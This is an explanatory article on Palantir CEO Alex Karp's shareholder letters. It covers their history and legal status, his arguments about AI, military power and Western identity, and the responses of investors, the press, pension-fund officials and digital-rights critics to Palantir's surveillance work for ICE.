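# Alex Karp's letters to Palantir shareholders on AI and Western power

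## What are Karp's shareholder letters, and how are they written?

Alex Karp, chief executive of the American software company Palantir Technologies, publishes a signed letter to shareholders each time the company reports its quarterly results. He gives sales figures in the letters, but he also writes about war, politics and philosophy. His main argument is that the West, by which he means the United States and its allies, depends on military and technological superiority, and that software companies have a duty to help the state. The letters are separate from the earnings call, in which Palantir's executives discuss the same results with analysts.

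Palantir sells software that pulls an organisation's scattered data into one system, where staff can search it, run models on it and act on the results. According to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the American securities regulator, the company began in 2003 with counterterrorism software for intelligence agencies and later took on commercial customers. It now has four main platforms. Gotham serves defence and intelligence users, Foundry is the general data platform, and Apollo installs and updates the others wherever a customer runs them. AIP, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, announced in April 2023, connects other firms' language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) to a customer's own data and operations. Gerut (2026) reported in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* that in the third quarter of 2026, sales to American companies overtook sales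 to the American government for the first time.

Karp founded Palantir with the investor Peter Thiel and others. Gurr (2026), in *Alex Karp, Palantir and „Dual Use“ in the Humanities*, recounts that Karp studied with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and then earned a doctorate in social theory at Frankfurt in 2002, with a thesis on how jargon, aggression and culture connect.

### History

Karp wrote his first letter of this kind to investors in August 2020, when Palantir filed to go public. Shen (2020), in *Palantir’s filing to go public invokes patriotism and attacks Silicon Valley*, remarked that it was an unusual letter for a technology executive. An annual letter followed on 14 February 2022. Palantir's *Annual Letter from the Chief Executive Officer* (2022) resembles the later letters, with Roman numerals above its parts and paragraphs of a sentence or two. In it, Karp uses the phrase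 "technocratic elite" for Silicon Valley leaders who, he says, neglect national defence and public opinion. The quarterly letters began on 9 May 2022. In the first, Fortune (2022) reported, Karp cited the German philosopher Theodor Adorno while complaining that genuine discourse in America had "withered".

In *How Palantir’s CEO forged a connection with investors*, the Fortune reporter Mathews counted 14 quarterly letters by October 2025, excluding a handful of occasional pieces on subjects such as software and war. In November, Mathews (2025) called the new letter the 15th in *Palantir quarterly revenue hits $1.2B, though shares dip in after-hours trading*.

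Palantir's *Events* page for investors lists 14 items titled "Letter from Alex Karp", one with every set of results from May 2022 to August 2025. There were three in 2022, four each in 2023 and 2024, and three in 2025 by August. The letters of November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 bring the total to 17. The Next Web's *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp* quotes another from 3 August 2026, and Gerut quotes the one of 2 November 2026, which is therefore the 19th. This count excludes the annual letter of February 2022, because the events page lists only "Accompanying Remarks" with that quarter's results. Including that letter and the 2020 letter brings the total to 21.

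### Authorship and purpose

Karp writes the letters with Nicholas Zamiska, who works in the chief executive's office. Lisa Gordon, Palantir's head of communications, told Mathews that she reads them before publication but "never" edits them, and that only Karp and Zamiska discuss the text. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the letters use phrases like "late capitalism" that few communications departments would approve. The letters run from a few hundred words to about 1,500, and Palantir publishes them in English, French and German.

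Karp and Zamiska also wrote *The Technological Republic* (2025), a book that expands on the themes of the letters. Semafor's *Is Alex Karp for real?* describes it as an attack on Silicon Valley for making trivial apps instead of technology that matters. Readers easily confuse the book with the letters. Karp quoted the book in his May 2025 letter, and the widely discussed "manifesto" of April 2026 (Fortune, 2026) comes from the book and is not a shareholder letter.

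Karp told Mathews that he writes the letters to explain the company directly to people who are trying to understand it, probably because they have put their own money into it. He had not wanted to hold earnings calls, which he thought were "BS". Palantir's customers include the American immigration enforcement agency and the Israeli military, and Karp would rather address the controversy over them than avoid it. He also hopes that readers will notice the "rigor of thought" behind the company's decisions.

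Karp's best reason is philosophical. He called the letters "a meandering proclamation of things we believe to be true", and said that people can find out whether they disagree only if somebody first lays out the assumptions. He does lay out assumptions freely, but he leaves the opposing case to others, at least in the letter examined below.

### Legal status

American companies report their quarterly results to the Securities and Exchange Commission on a form called an 8-K. Palantir's *Form 8-K* of 7 November 2022 includes Karp's letter as an exhibit, alongside the press release. Palantir states that it has "furnished" both documents and that neither counts as "filed" for the purposes of Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

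Section 18 lets investors sue over a false or misleading statement in a filed document if they relied on it when they bought or sold shares and lost money as a result. They do not have to prove an intent to deceive; the defendant has to show good faith. Section 18 does not cover a furnished letter, and the regulator's rules treat earnings announcements the same way by default. The general prohibition on securities fraud still covers the letter, but investors suing under it have the harder task of proving that the company misled the market knowingly or recklessly.

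A long notice on forward-looking statements follows Karp's signature. A 1995 law protects companies from private suits over forecasts that fail, if they label the forecasts and name the risks. Palantir therefore lists many words that can identify a forecast, such as "believe", "expect", "anticipate" and "potential". Karp uses two of them when he writes that he believes British revenue has the potential to grow significantly. Palantir also disclaims any duty to update the letter, does not vouch for the outside statistics in it, and tells recipients that they are "solely responsible" for their own assessment of the company.

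A reader who wants to hold Palantir to its claims therefore has to distinguish between statements about past revenue, forecasts, and political claims. Readers can check past revenue against the audited accounts in the annual report, which Palantir does file. A forecast gives them little to sue over, but anyone can check two years later whether it came true. No court will hear a shareholder's complaint that software turned out not to be how nations defend their values, so readers have to judge the political claims on the arguments and evidence Karp gives.

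### The letter of November 2022

The letter attached to that 8-K is a good example of how Karp structures his letters. Palantir's *Letter to Shareholders* (2022) has seven parts, and the first is mostly about revenue. Palantir's US revenue grew from $253 million in the twelve months to September 2019 to $1.1 billion three years later, a compound growth rate of 64% a year. British revenue rose by a third in a year, from $160 million to $213 million. Karp then writes that some countries in continental Europe, including Germany, "have fallen behind the United States" in their willingness to adopt software that upsets existing habits, and that attempts to build another Silicon Valley there have had mixed results. By the end of part I, he has moved from comparing regional sales to ranking national cultures. He does not discuss the possibility that German institutions looked at Palantir's product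 and decided against it for reasons of their own.

Karp chose figures that favored the company. Palantir's press release of the same day reported growth over the previous year of 22% for the whole company and 31% for the United States; the 64% figure measures growth since 2019. The release also reported a net loss of $124 million for the quarter, which Karp's letter doesn't mention. In part VI he instead cites $2.4 billion in the bank, no debt, and $461 million of operating cash flow over two years. None of this is false, since pay in shares, which came to $140 million that quarter, and falls in the value of investments both reduce profit without using cash.

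In Part II, a sales report, Karp says Palantir has won over the early adopters and can now set up new customers within minutes. Part III, the one people remember, opens with "Our software is at war, in Europe and around the world." In the next sentence, Karp generalizes that software is how nations "impose and defend their values". He then turns to the contracts Palantir signed in the quarter, which were worth $1.3 billion, including $987 million with the American government. Karp attributes the increase mainly to work for the military, which was giving AI and machine learning to soldiers at the front. He sees this as a sign that Palantir is moving "from insurgent outsider to incumbent".

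The letter persuades largely through the order of its points. Karp brings up the $1.3 billion after a war and a theory of nations, so it looks like proof of what he says about both. The sum shows that the American government was ready to commit a lot of money to Palantir's software, but Karp offers no evidence that the software helped anyone win. He does not name Ukraine himself. The word appears once in the document, in the legal notice, where Palantir lists the Russian invasion among the risks to its business.

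The sum is also less certain than it looks, because total contract value, as Palantir defines it in the press release, assumes that customers take up every option and cancel nothing. Most of the contracts have termination clauses, some of which let customers cancel simply for their own convenience.

In part IV Karp attributes the shortage of competitors to the difficulty of building such a system, in which users first define the objects in their world and then attach data to them. In part V he writes that the number of new customers more than doubled in a year. The press release doesn't include that figure in its highlights, which show growth of 66% in all customers and a doubling only among American companies, from 59 to 132. Karp adds that the metaverse and other pursuits of the technocratic elite may be luxury goods but data platforms are not, and that managers who used to be rewarded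 for elaborate data plans without results are running out of time.

Here Karp quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein, in English and in German: "To think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule." Wittgenstein meant that a rule needs some check outside the follower's own head. If believing that one follows it were enough, nobody could get it wrong, and there would be no rule to follow. Karp applies this to companies that announce a working software platform and do not have one. The fit is loose, because Wittgenstein was asking how rule-following is possible at all, while Karp is complaining that some managers say they have done things they have not done, which requires no philosophy. But the quotation turns a pitch against half-hearted data projects into a charge of self-deception. The same test applies to Palantir, since believing that it is defending the West does not mean that it is.

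In part VII, Karp praises engineers uninterested in grand theories, says he hires across the political spectrum, and dismisses the "theater and posturing of the political class". He closes by arguing that political and moral questions "often presuppose competency", since one can only really ask whether to eliminate an adversary on the battlefield if one has the technical means to do it. He writes that Palantir builds the software that makes such discussions possible, and that "the instruments we are crafting are sharp".

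As a general claim, this is wrong, because people can and do argue about a weapon before they have it. Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. The claim has some truth, since an army that cannot hit a target has no practical decision to make about hitting it. If it were right in general, it would suit Palantir very well, because the supplier would always come before the moral debate.

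Across the seven parts, Karp repeatedly pairs a result with a group it should embarrass: German institutions, the technocratic elite, the managers, the political class. Sales are evidence of demand, but he treats them as proof that the company's doubters were wrong. He was blunter in a 2025 interview with Mathews, where he said of that quarter's results, "These numbers validate we were right." The results do validate the product, but a firm with useful software and a government customer ready to spend would report much the same numbers whether or not Karp's view of the West were correct. He was still writing this way in November 2026, when, Gerut reported, he called the quarter's growth "absolutely striking" and wrote that every industry in the world would "either be remade or set briskly aside".

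### Quotation

Karp has cited many others since Wittgenstein. The May 2025 letter has the densest references of any known letter, and Newsio (2025) reposted a CNBC report that gives the passages. Karp argued for defending the United States by citing Augustine, who held that all men deserve equal love but that, since nobody can do good to everyone, one should give special regard to those whom time, place or circumstance has brought close. He took the phrase "by their fruits" from the Gospel of Matthew as the standard for judging cultures and companies over a long period. He used the French novelist Michel Houellebecq to criticize modern elites, who claim moral and intellectual superiority where the old nobility could claim only birth. He ended with Richard Nixon. As McKenna (2025) notes in *Defense contractor Palantir says a ‘massive cultural shift in the U.S.’*, Nixon told his staff on the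 day he resigned that those who hate you do not win unless you hate them.

Other letters have drawn on the political scientist Samuel Huntington and the poet W. B. Yeats. In August 2026, Karp described Palantir's business as having "Marxist overtones and undertones," a line The Next Web reported.

"We're writing to people we believe to be intellectually curious and intelligent," Karp told Mathews, people who "will figure out things on their own". The quotations are partly a compliment to such readers. They also support claims that revenue figures cannot, such as that Americans should put their own country first. Augustine at least offers a reason for that, though a contestable one, since special regard for one's neighbours does not obviously extend to building weapons for them.

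The quotation from Matthew suits Karp even better. Newsio shows that he called financial performance a "crude yardstick" of worth in the same letter, but the letter is full of record sales, and a reader who accepts that a company may be judged by its fruits can easily take those sales as the fruits. The Nixon line has had less effect on Karp himself. Six months later, in what Mathews counted as the 15th letter, he described some of his detractors as sunk in "deranged and self-destructive befuddlement".

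## What do the letters argue about AI, the West and Silicon Valley?

Karp built up his argument piece by piece, in letters published between 2020 and 2026. In logical order, which is not the order of publication, it runs as follows:

1. The West rose through force more than through ideas. Karp ended his annual letter of February 2025 with a passage in which Samuel Huntington credits the West's rise to "its superiority in applying organized violence", as The Stack reported.
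2. Software, and now AI, is a means of force. "Our welfare and security", Karp wrote at the start of the 2020 letter, "depend on effective software". In April 2023, in an extra letter announcing AIP, he gave the example of a military analyst who puts questions to the system. He took up the theme again in February 2024.
3. Companies that America made possible owe it their help, and much of Silicon Valley withholds it. In Palantir's *Annual Letter* (2022), Karp complained that "the governing elite simply does not bear the costs of our nation's defense".
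4. A country needs a shared identity that leaves some values out. In November 2025 Karp called for one that favours "certain ideas, values, culture, and ways of living at the exclusion of others", a passage that Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Thinks the Haters Are ‘Confounded’ By His Success* reproduced.
5. Institutions must control their own AI. In August 2026, The Stack reported, Karp warned of the risks of handing the makers of language models "the keys to their institutions". His November prediction that every industry would be remade or set aside covered banks, insurers and hospitals, Gerut reported.

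A reader can accept any one of these and reject the next, so the links between them matter as much as the steps.

### Huntington on organised violence

The sentence comes from a passage about European expansion after 1500 in Huntington's *The Clash of Civilizations* (1996). Huntington argues that a few European states came to rule much of the world because they had ocean-going ships and well-drilled troops, and later the weapons, transport and medicine of the Industrial Revolution. Some historians dispute even this explanation. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no decisive military advantage in Asia or Africa for most of the period, and that they expanded by deferring to local rulers and finding allies among them.

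Even if Huntington was right about how the West rose, his claim is about history and doesn't establish what anyone should do now. To draw a policy from it, Karp must also assume that whatever made the West dominant still keeps it dominant, and that this dominance is worth keeping. The passage ends, "Westerners often forget this fact; non-Westerners never do", which can be read as a warning about resentment at least as easily as a reason to arm.

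Some of the advice in Huntington's last chapter suits Karp. Huntington wants the West to maintain its technological and military superiority over other civilisations, and he wants Americans to reaffirm their Western identity and reject multiculturalism, which is close to Karp's fourth step. But he also warns that Western intervention in other civilisations' affairs is probably the most dangerous source of instability in the world. He proposes an "abstention rule", under which the leading states stay out of conflicts inside other civilisations, and he asks the West to think of its culture as unique rather than universal. Karp closes his letter with Huntington's sentence about violence, which does not reflect this advice to avoid intervention.

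### Software as a means of force

The second step is better supported than it first appears. Huntington's phrase is "organized violence", and much of the European advantage he describes lay in drill, supply and coordination. Palantir sells software that helps with coordination. If an analyst can ask a question in ordinary language and get an answer from an army's own records, the army may find out sooner where its ammunition is, or where the enemy's is, which is a military advantage.

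Software is not necessarily the main means of force, since an army with excellent software still needs enough shells. Palantir's own executives do not talk as if software were the main means either. According to The Stack, chief technology officer Shyam Sankar spoke of "a great re-industrialization" on the February 2025 earnings call and promoted Warp Speed, a Palantir product for running factories.

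Software is also easier to match than a fleet. On the same call Sankar described the engineering in r1, a Chinese language model, as "exquisite", and told listeners not to assume that the Chinese only copy. If power now depends on software, and rivals can catch up within months, the superiority in Karp's first step is much harder to keep. Karp could argue that this is a reason to hurry, and it is, but it also means that the lead he wants may never be secure, however much the West spends.

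### Deterrence and the arms race

The obvious objection is that such appeals feed an arms race, in which each side builds because the other is building and both end up poorer and in more danger. Palantir executive Sankar accepted the description on the February 2025 call, saying "We are in an AI arms race".

Karp replies that strength deters. He states this most clearly outside the letters, in the manifesto of April 2026. According to Fortune, he and Zamiska write there that the next era of deterrence will rest on AI and that America's adversaries "will not pause" to debate whether to build AI weapons. On a 2023 earnings call, he similarly predicted that undemocratic regimes would not let moral considerations restrain their AI. At a public event in September 2026, he said that for countries in general, falling behind in AI may be more dangerous than the harm AI does, according to IANS's *Being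 left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026).

The prisoner's dilemma, a model from game theory, shows where the two sides disagree. Two rivals each choose to arm or to hold back. Suppose each would most like to arm alone, then for both to hold back, then for both to arm, and would least like to hold back alone. Each then does better by arming whatever the other does, so both arm, even though both would prefer that neither did. Karp is right that a country that holds back alone gets the worst result, but his reply leaves out an agreement that would let both hold back. Rivals have sometimes reached one. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, though neither trusted the other.

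The ranking might also be wrong. If both rivals would rather hold back together than arm alone, each has reason to arm only if it believes the other will, and an executive who keeps announcing that the other side will never pause is helping to bring about the race he warns of. Which situation the United States and China are in depends on their preferences, which Karp's letters cannot establish. The difficulty of verification does strongly support his case. An agreement on military AI would be harder to verify than the 1972 agreement because inspectors can count missile silos but cannot easily measure what a model can do.

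That same difficulty weakens deterrence, though. A threat deters an adversary only if the adversary knows about the capability, believes its owner would use it, and expects to be left alone if it behaves. Adversaries are likely to know about nuclear weapons because a test explosion is hard to miss. They are much less likely to know about secret software, and a country that shows its software off gives them a chance to work around it.

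Huntington's account doesn't support Karp here either. In it, the European empires used their superiority to conquer people, which is evidence that a large military lead makes conquest possible, while deterrence is supposed to prevent it. Karp can still argue that a democracy with such a lead would behave better than the empires did, but that argument depends heavily on the country's values, which the passage he chose plays down.

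### The debt to the state

Karp writes in the February 2022 letter that the country where Palantir was founded made possible everything the company has built, and that Palantir "will not back down from defending those who defend us". Philosophers call this an argument from gratitude or fair play: those who benefit from an arrangement that others sustain should help sustain it. The argument is strong against a company that relies on American courts, universities and security while treating the army as someone else's responsibility.

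Karp's argument establishes that the company owes America something, but it could meet that obligation through taxes or through work on public health or the power grid. A firm that makes payroll software has benefited from America about as much as Palantir has, and few people think it must therefore build targeting systems. To conclude that a company should build weapons, Karp has to add that the state needs this particular help, that few others can provide it, and that the state will use it justly. The first two claims are factual and sometimes true, but engineers who refuse military work usually dispute the third.

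In the 2020 letter, Karp gave his best answer to the question of who decides what is just. He wrote that Silicon Valley may know more than most about building software but does not know more about "how society should be organized or what justice requires". He evidently means that citizens and their governments should decide these questions. This is a good argument against an executive who wants to overrule an elected government, but it works less well against one who merely turns down a contract, because the government can hire another company, as the Pentagon did when Google left Project Maven and Palantir took the work.

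Karp makes some judgements himself rather than leaving them all to the state. "We have chosen sides", he wrote in the same letter, as Fortune's Lucinda Shen reported, and a company that chooses sides has made a judgement about justice. In February 2022 he admitted that Palantir's software had both saved and taken lives. The customer decides whether to strike, but people at Palantir decide whether to sell to that customer, what the operator sees on the screen, and whether the software keeps a record that an investigator could read afterwards. They would still be responsible for those choices even if they had a duty to help the state.

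Another problem is that Karp directs his complaints in the February 2022 letter at three different groups. He says that consumer internet companies live by selling personal information ("Our inner lives are for sale"), that the governing elite leaves the burden of defence to others, and that the technocratic elite thinks the big moral questions are settled. Some people may belong to all three groups, but Karp doesn't show that the groups largely overlap.

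Karp's complaint about data can also be made against Palantir. As Fortune's Mathews observed, Karp attacks technology companies for making money from people's most intimate data and then asks people to trust Palantir with it. Karp answers that Palantir charges for software and does not sell data belonging to others. This distinction is real and meets the objection to advertising. But it does not address fears about what a government might do with the data, since an immigration agency can use it to find and deport a person without anyone selling it.

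### A shared identity

By 2025 Karp was asking for national unity as well as help with defence. Mathews quotes him as writing that the United States "has lost a sense of confidence, self-possession, and internal resolve". In the November 2025 letter he proposed to remedy this by returning to "a shared national experience" built on a common identity.

A weak reading of this claim is hard to deny, because every political community excludes some values. A country with free elections, for example, has excluded hereditary rule. On a stronger reading, the claim is a programme for deciding which of a country's residents live in the right way, and its consequences depend on what is excluded and who decides. Karp names no excluded value in the sentence that Gizmodo quotes, so readers with quite different lists in mind can agree with him, which broadens the letter's appeal but weakens its argument.

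The fourth step is also hard to reconcile with the first. If the West owes its position to violence and not to its values, it is not obvious why it should now need shared values so badly. The most likely answer is that people are more willing to fight and pay taxes for a country they feel they belong to. That may well be true, but it treats ideas and values as a source of power, after Karp had used Huntington to argue that they mattered less than violence.

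It fits badly with the 2020 letter too, in which Karp told engineers that skill with software gave them no special knowledge of how to organise society. Five years later, he used a letter accompanying Palantir's results to explain how society should be organised. He is entitled to his opinion as a citizen, but by his own standard Palantir's success gives it no extra weight.

### From consumer internet companies to AI laboratories

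In the letters of 2020 and 2022, Karp's main opponents were engineers who avoided military work and companies that sold advertising. By August 2026 they were the companies that build language models. Karp wrote that many of these "intend, knowingly or otherwise, to capture the means of production of their purported partners". Nobody can intend something unknowingly, so the charge makes more sense as one about incentives. On that reading, a laboratory that sees how thousands of businesses work will become able to do that work itself, whatever its founders want.

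In 2022 Karp called consumer software "essentially parasitic" because it lived off its users' personal information. In 2026 he made much the same complaint about suppliers that take know-how from the institutions using their products. Both times he presented Palantir as a supplier that takes nothing from its customers.

The shift from government to commercial customers is smaller than it appears in the letters. Karp's 2020 letter was largely about the defence of the West, yet Shen reported that commercial customers had brought in 53% of Palantir's $743 million of revenue the year before. She noted that the company's prospectus put the possible government market at $63 billion and the commercial one at $56 billion, so Karp was stressing the customers he hoped to win. In February 2022 he was already writing that every large organisation in the world was becoming a software company. By 2026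 his emphasis had changed, and American companies were paying Palantir slightly more than the American government was.

Palantir calls its remedy sovereign AI. When a company uses a language model over the internet, its documents and instructions go to the model maker's servers, and only a contract limits what happens to them there. The alternative is to download an open-weight model, which is available to anybody, run it on machines the company controls and train it further on the company's own records. The company then keeps control of the resulting model. According to 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Palantir's chief revenue officer, Ryan Taylor, said on the November 2026 call that the defence contractor L3Harris had taken less than 48 hours to make such a model outperform the leading commercial one it had been using, and had cut costs by 95% in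 preliminary results. Tampa General, a hospital, is using the approach to keep sensitive data on its own premises.

The worry about dependence is reasonable and the remedy can work, but it shifts the dependence to Palantir. To praise Palantir, Taylor also quoted the chip maker Nvidia, which had trained a model of its own on its expertise: "We couldn't have started this process until we built the workflows in Palantir." A customer in that position no longer needs the laboratory but relies a good deal on Palantir. At the September event, Karp's list of what a country must have to compete in AI included computing power, control of the models and the ability to manage data. By that test, a customer that can manage its data only with Palantir's software is not yet sovereign, and several European governments have reached a similar conclusion about the company.

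Palantir has a commercial interest in this argument. It builds no large language models of its own, as The Information pointed out, so a laboratory that sells directly to businesses could displace it. When Palantir published nine points on AI sovereignty in July 2026, Constantin (2026), in *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto takes aim at the labs*, called them a principle that "neatly sells Palantir". Palantir's claim that the laboratories take their customers' know-how may still be right, but readers have reason to want independent evidence for it.

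The fifth step, which concerns any bank or hospital that has secrets, also has no clear connection with the first four, which concern a nation. Karp supplied a connection in August 2026, not in the letters but on the call and in interviews, where The Stack reported him attacking a "tiny group of people" who "don't support war fighters" and yet think they deserve the country's means of production. On this argument, a country that depends on the laboratories is weaker if they will not help its army. That is intelligible, but it holds only if the laboratories do refuse.

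One Karp quotation from November 2026 is probably not from the letter. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp* (2026) quotes him as saying that sovereign AI is imposing "the most dramatic dichotomy between haves and have nots" he has seen in 30 years of business. The page gives the time as 4:06 p.m. in New York, and the earnings call began at 5 p.m., so the quotation cannot come from that call, although Karp had used the same contrast on the February call. Dina (2026), in *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*, was also quoting him on sovereign AI before the call started. That leaves the documents Palantir published when the market closed. The press release is the most likely source, because 24/7 Wall St. gives the same time for a second Karp quotation, a list of growth rates typical of such releases. It is safer to treat the line as a press statement until someone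 finds it in the letter.

### Sales as evidence

In November 2025, Karp again treated Palantir's growth as vindication, writing that the company's rise had "confounded most financial analysts and the chattering class" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Even if analysts misjudged Palantir's sales, they could still be right about Huntington.

The contracts that Taylor described on the November 2026 call are weak evidence for Karp's thesis about the defence of the West, because they would be about as likely if the thesis were false. A home appliance company went from a $1 million pilot to a contract worth $15 million a year, and an apparel company went from $2.5 million to $11.5 million. McCarthy, a construction firm, expects to save 30,000 hours a year on writing terms for its subcontractors. These customers probably bought the software because it saves them money. As Palantir sells more to companies like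 these, its total revenue becomes weaker evidence for that thesis.

In February 2022 Karp also attributed Palantir's American growth partly to the "fundamental plasticity of this country's organizational culture". By the third quarter of 2026, the United States accounted for 84% of revenue. Fortune (2026) objected in February that Palantir had itself chosen to concentrate on the American market, saying it lacked the "bandwidth" for more complex work abroad. That choice would also raise the American share of sales, so the 84% figure doesn't show how much is due to American openness.

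Government sales are better evidence, though for a narrower claim. The American government paid Palantir $953 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. Some of the officials who bought the software have seen it used in operations that outsiders know nothing about, and their willingness to pay more supports Karp's second step, that software now matters to military power. It doesn't show whether that power is used well or whether engineers have a duty to supply it.

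## How have investors, critics and officials responded?

### Investors

The most devoted readers of the letters are small shareholders. Amit Kukreja, who has invested in Palantir since 2021 and runs a popular YouTube channel on investing, reads each new letter aloud on a livestream. He told Mathews that people mock Karp for speaking in abstractions, but that "when you really dig into them, it's the most real thing you could say". He guessed that Karp's following had grown a hundredfold in a year. Palantir's shares also soared to record highs over the same period, which would have attracted readers whatever Karp wrote.

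Analysts mostly argue about Palantir's share price. Before the February 2026 results, RBC analysts set a target of $50 for the stock, which had closed at $147.76, because they could not explain why Palantir was the most expensive software company they covered. They also mentioned "rising concerns around privacy and ethics". William Blair analysts upgraded the stock because it looked less expensive compared with private AI companies and the Trump administration kept buying from Palantir. The Daily Upside's *Palantir CEO Calls Earnings Beat a ‘Cosmic Reward’ for Loyalty* set out both views and gave an average target of about $202. *These State Pension Funds Invest in Palantir* (Moore, 2026) reports that the investor Michael Burry valued the stock at $46 because he thinks the company's accounts look more like those of a consulting firm. Karp answers that the usual measures of value "no longer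 apply".

There is little evidence that Karp's letters and moves in Palantir's share price are connected. They can seem connected because journalists often report both in the same article.

| Letter | Karp's tone | Results | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | "This is our moment" | Loss of $101 million, wider than expected | Down more than 20% that day |
| November 2025 | Critics in "befuddlement" | Revenue up 63% | Down nearly 8% afterwards |
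| February 2026 | A "cosmic reward of sorts" | Revenue up 70% | Up 5% to 8% in late trading |
| November 2026 | Growth "absolutely striking" | Revenue up 96% | Up 1.5%, then down 3.6% after hours |

*Peter Thiel's surveillance firm warns the world 'significantly underestimates' the risk* (Marquardt, 2022) gives the figures for 2022, and Gerut gives those for November 2026. For February 2026, The Daily Upside reported that the shares rose over 5%, while Fortune (2026) reported a rise of nearly 8%. The shares sometimes rose and sometimes fell, although Karp was exultant every time.

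The timing also makes it impossible to isolate the effect of a letter. On 2 February 2026, Palantir released its results, a new investor presentation and the letter, according to its filing with the securities regulator (Palantir, 2026). Karp then spoke to analysts on the earnings call. Traders were reacting to all of this, to the sales forecast and to other market news. In November 2026, other technology stocks were already falling because investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off. A letter published on a day with no other news would be a better test, but even the extra letter of April 2023 came with a new product.

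### The press

Reporters tend to treat the letters as a source of quotations. Marquardt's article on the May 2022 letter is largely a list of its most memorable lines, including Karp's advice that leaders "inhabit the mind and aims of an adversary". The Huntington passage on organised violence has received wider attention than most. Smith writes in *The philosopher king of Palantir* that Time magazine mentioned the passage when it put Karp on its list of the 100 most influential people.

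Gizmodo's reviewer engaged more closely with the November 2025 letter, in which Karp called for a common identity and said it was a mistake to "casually proclaim the equality of all cultures". Some of the review is abuse, such as a suggestion that Karp has a "mental pathology". The stronger part disputes Karp's claim that Palantir's rise had confounded its critics. The reviewer argued that it was no surprise Palantir was making money, because AI was driving the economy and the company sold it to the Pentagon and the immigration authorities, which both had their largest budgets ever.

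This is a good reply to Karp's boast but only a partial explanation, because most companies selling software in the same boom grew much more slowly than 63% a year. The reviewer also found it odd that Karp told shareholders about Palantir's value "in the vulgar, financial sense", as if their returns were an afterthought. The phrase is odder still in a letter that cites sales growth to show that the critics were wrong.

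### Surveillance and the February 2026 letter

The clearest exchange between Karp and a reader began with his letter of 2 February 2026. Federal agents had shot dead two American citizens in Minneapolis in January, and companies working for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) were under pressure to explain themselves. Karp did not mention Minnesota in the letter, but argued that technology like Palantir's is "the single most effective means of guarding against incursions into our private lives", according to LexisNexis' *Palantir CEO defends surveillance tech as US government contracts boost sales*.

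He was referring to the software's granular permissions and audit logs. Granular permissions attach rules to individual records, or single fields within them, so an official might see a person's address but not their medical history. Audit logs record who looked at what and when, so a supervisor or court can check afterwards. An agency that keeps its files in shared folders can do neither very well, and Karp is right that a government wanting to restrain its own staff is better off with these tools.

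Karp says the software lets the state see "only what ought to be seen", but someone has to write the rules that define what that is. If a government decides that immigration officers may read health records, the software will enforce that decision as reliably as it would have enforced a ban. The controls therefore restrain an official who breaks the policy much better than they restrain the people who set it, although Karp had promised constraints on the government itself. Connecting the data also creates some of the power that then needs limiting. An officer who once had to ask several agencies for records may now get them in one search, without the delays that protected people, even if unintentionally.

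Two days later Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, cited Karp's letter in asking Palantir's independent directors to commission an outside assessment of the company's work for ICE and the Department of Homeland Security, and to publish any findings that were not commercially secret. Levine is a trustee of the city's five public pension systems, which held $457 million of Palantir shares through index funds and other passive investments, according to Bloomberg's *New York's pension funds scrutinize Palantir over ICE contract*. The New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026) was addressed to board member Alexandra Schiff. It quoted Karp's claim that the software helps prevent "an unconstitutional intrusion into the private lives of citizens", and argued that when a company describes its government work in terms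 of values, its board has a "heightened obligation" to check them.

A chief executive's prose probably does not change the directors' legal duties. Levine's stronger arguments came from Palantir's own record. In 2020 the company said it had "purposefully" declined to work for the ICE division that carries out deportations, because of the risk of disproportionate enforcement. Levine cited press reports that it had since expanded its work there. He also noted that the board had no lead independent director, and that Uber and Airbnb had commissioned similar assessments.

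The Washington Free Beacon's *NYC Comptroller Harasses Palantir Over ICE's Use Of Its Technology* objected that Levine, a Democrat, presumed to know better than Palantir's executives how to serve shareholders. It added that the city had paid Palantir just over $5 million between 2011 and 2016, about half of it for police software. Those old contracts have little bearing on whether an assessment is a good idea now. The complaint about shareholders is stronger, because Palantir's sales to the American government had just risen 66% in a year and Levine offered no estimate of what the ICE work might cost investors.

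Palantir did not immediately respond to Bloomberg about Levine's request, and did not respond to Moore, who asked in March how it would answer the comptrollers. It did engage with New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, who had sent Karp similar questions in January. Its fullest public defence was a letter of 6 March to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Palantir (2026) wrote that every action on its platforms leaves a permanent log entry, that it treats the law as a minimum, and that "there is always the risk of misuse". It argued that a company protects rights better by working with the institutions that affect them than by staying away.

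The two sides disagree most concretely about ELITE, a Palantir tool that ICE uses. Palantir says the tool finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final deportation orders. EFF cites sworn testimony in Oregon that agents used it to decide where to carry out sweeps, and a leaked user guide with instructions for switching off filters and displaying every target in a dataset. The guide doesn't show that anyone bypassed Palantir's controls, because the filters change what is displayed, not what operators are permitted to access. But agents could apparently use the tool this broadly with all the controls working, which is a problem for Karp's argument.

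EFF also objects that logs protect people only if somebody reads them and acts on what they find. It points out that authoritarian governments have kept detailed records of their own abuses. EFF asked Palantir which reports of misuse it had received and what it had changed in response. Palantir gave no examples, citing confidentiality.

In June 2026, shareholders voted on a broader assessment that would cover all of Palantir's products. An order of Catholic sisters had proposed it the previous December, before Karp's letter. The board opposed it, arguing that it would produce nothing "materially useful" and citing confidentiality agreements. However, the proposal's text, as reproduced in PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*, let the company leave out proprietary information. The proposal received 12.47% of the votes.

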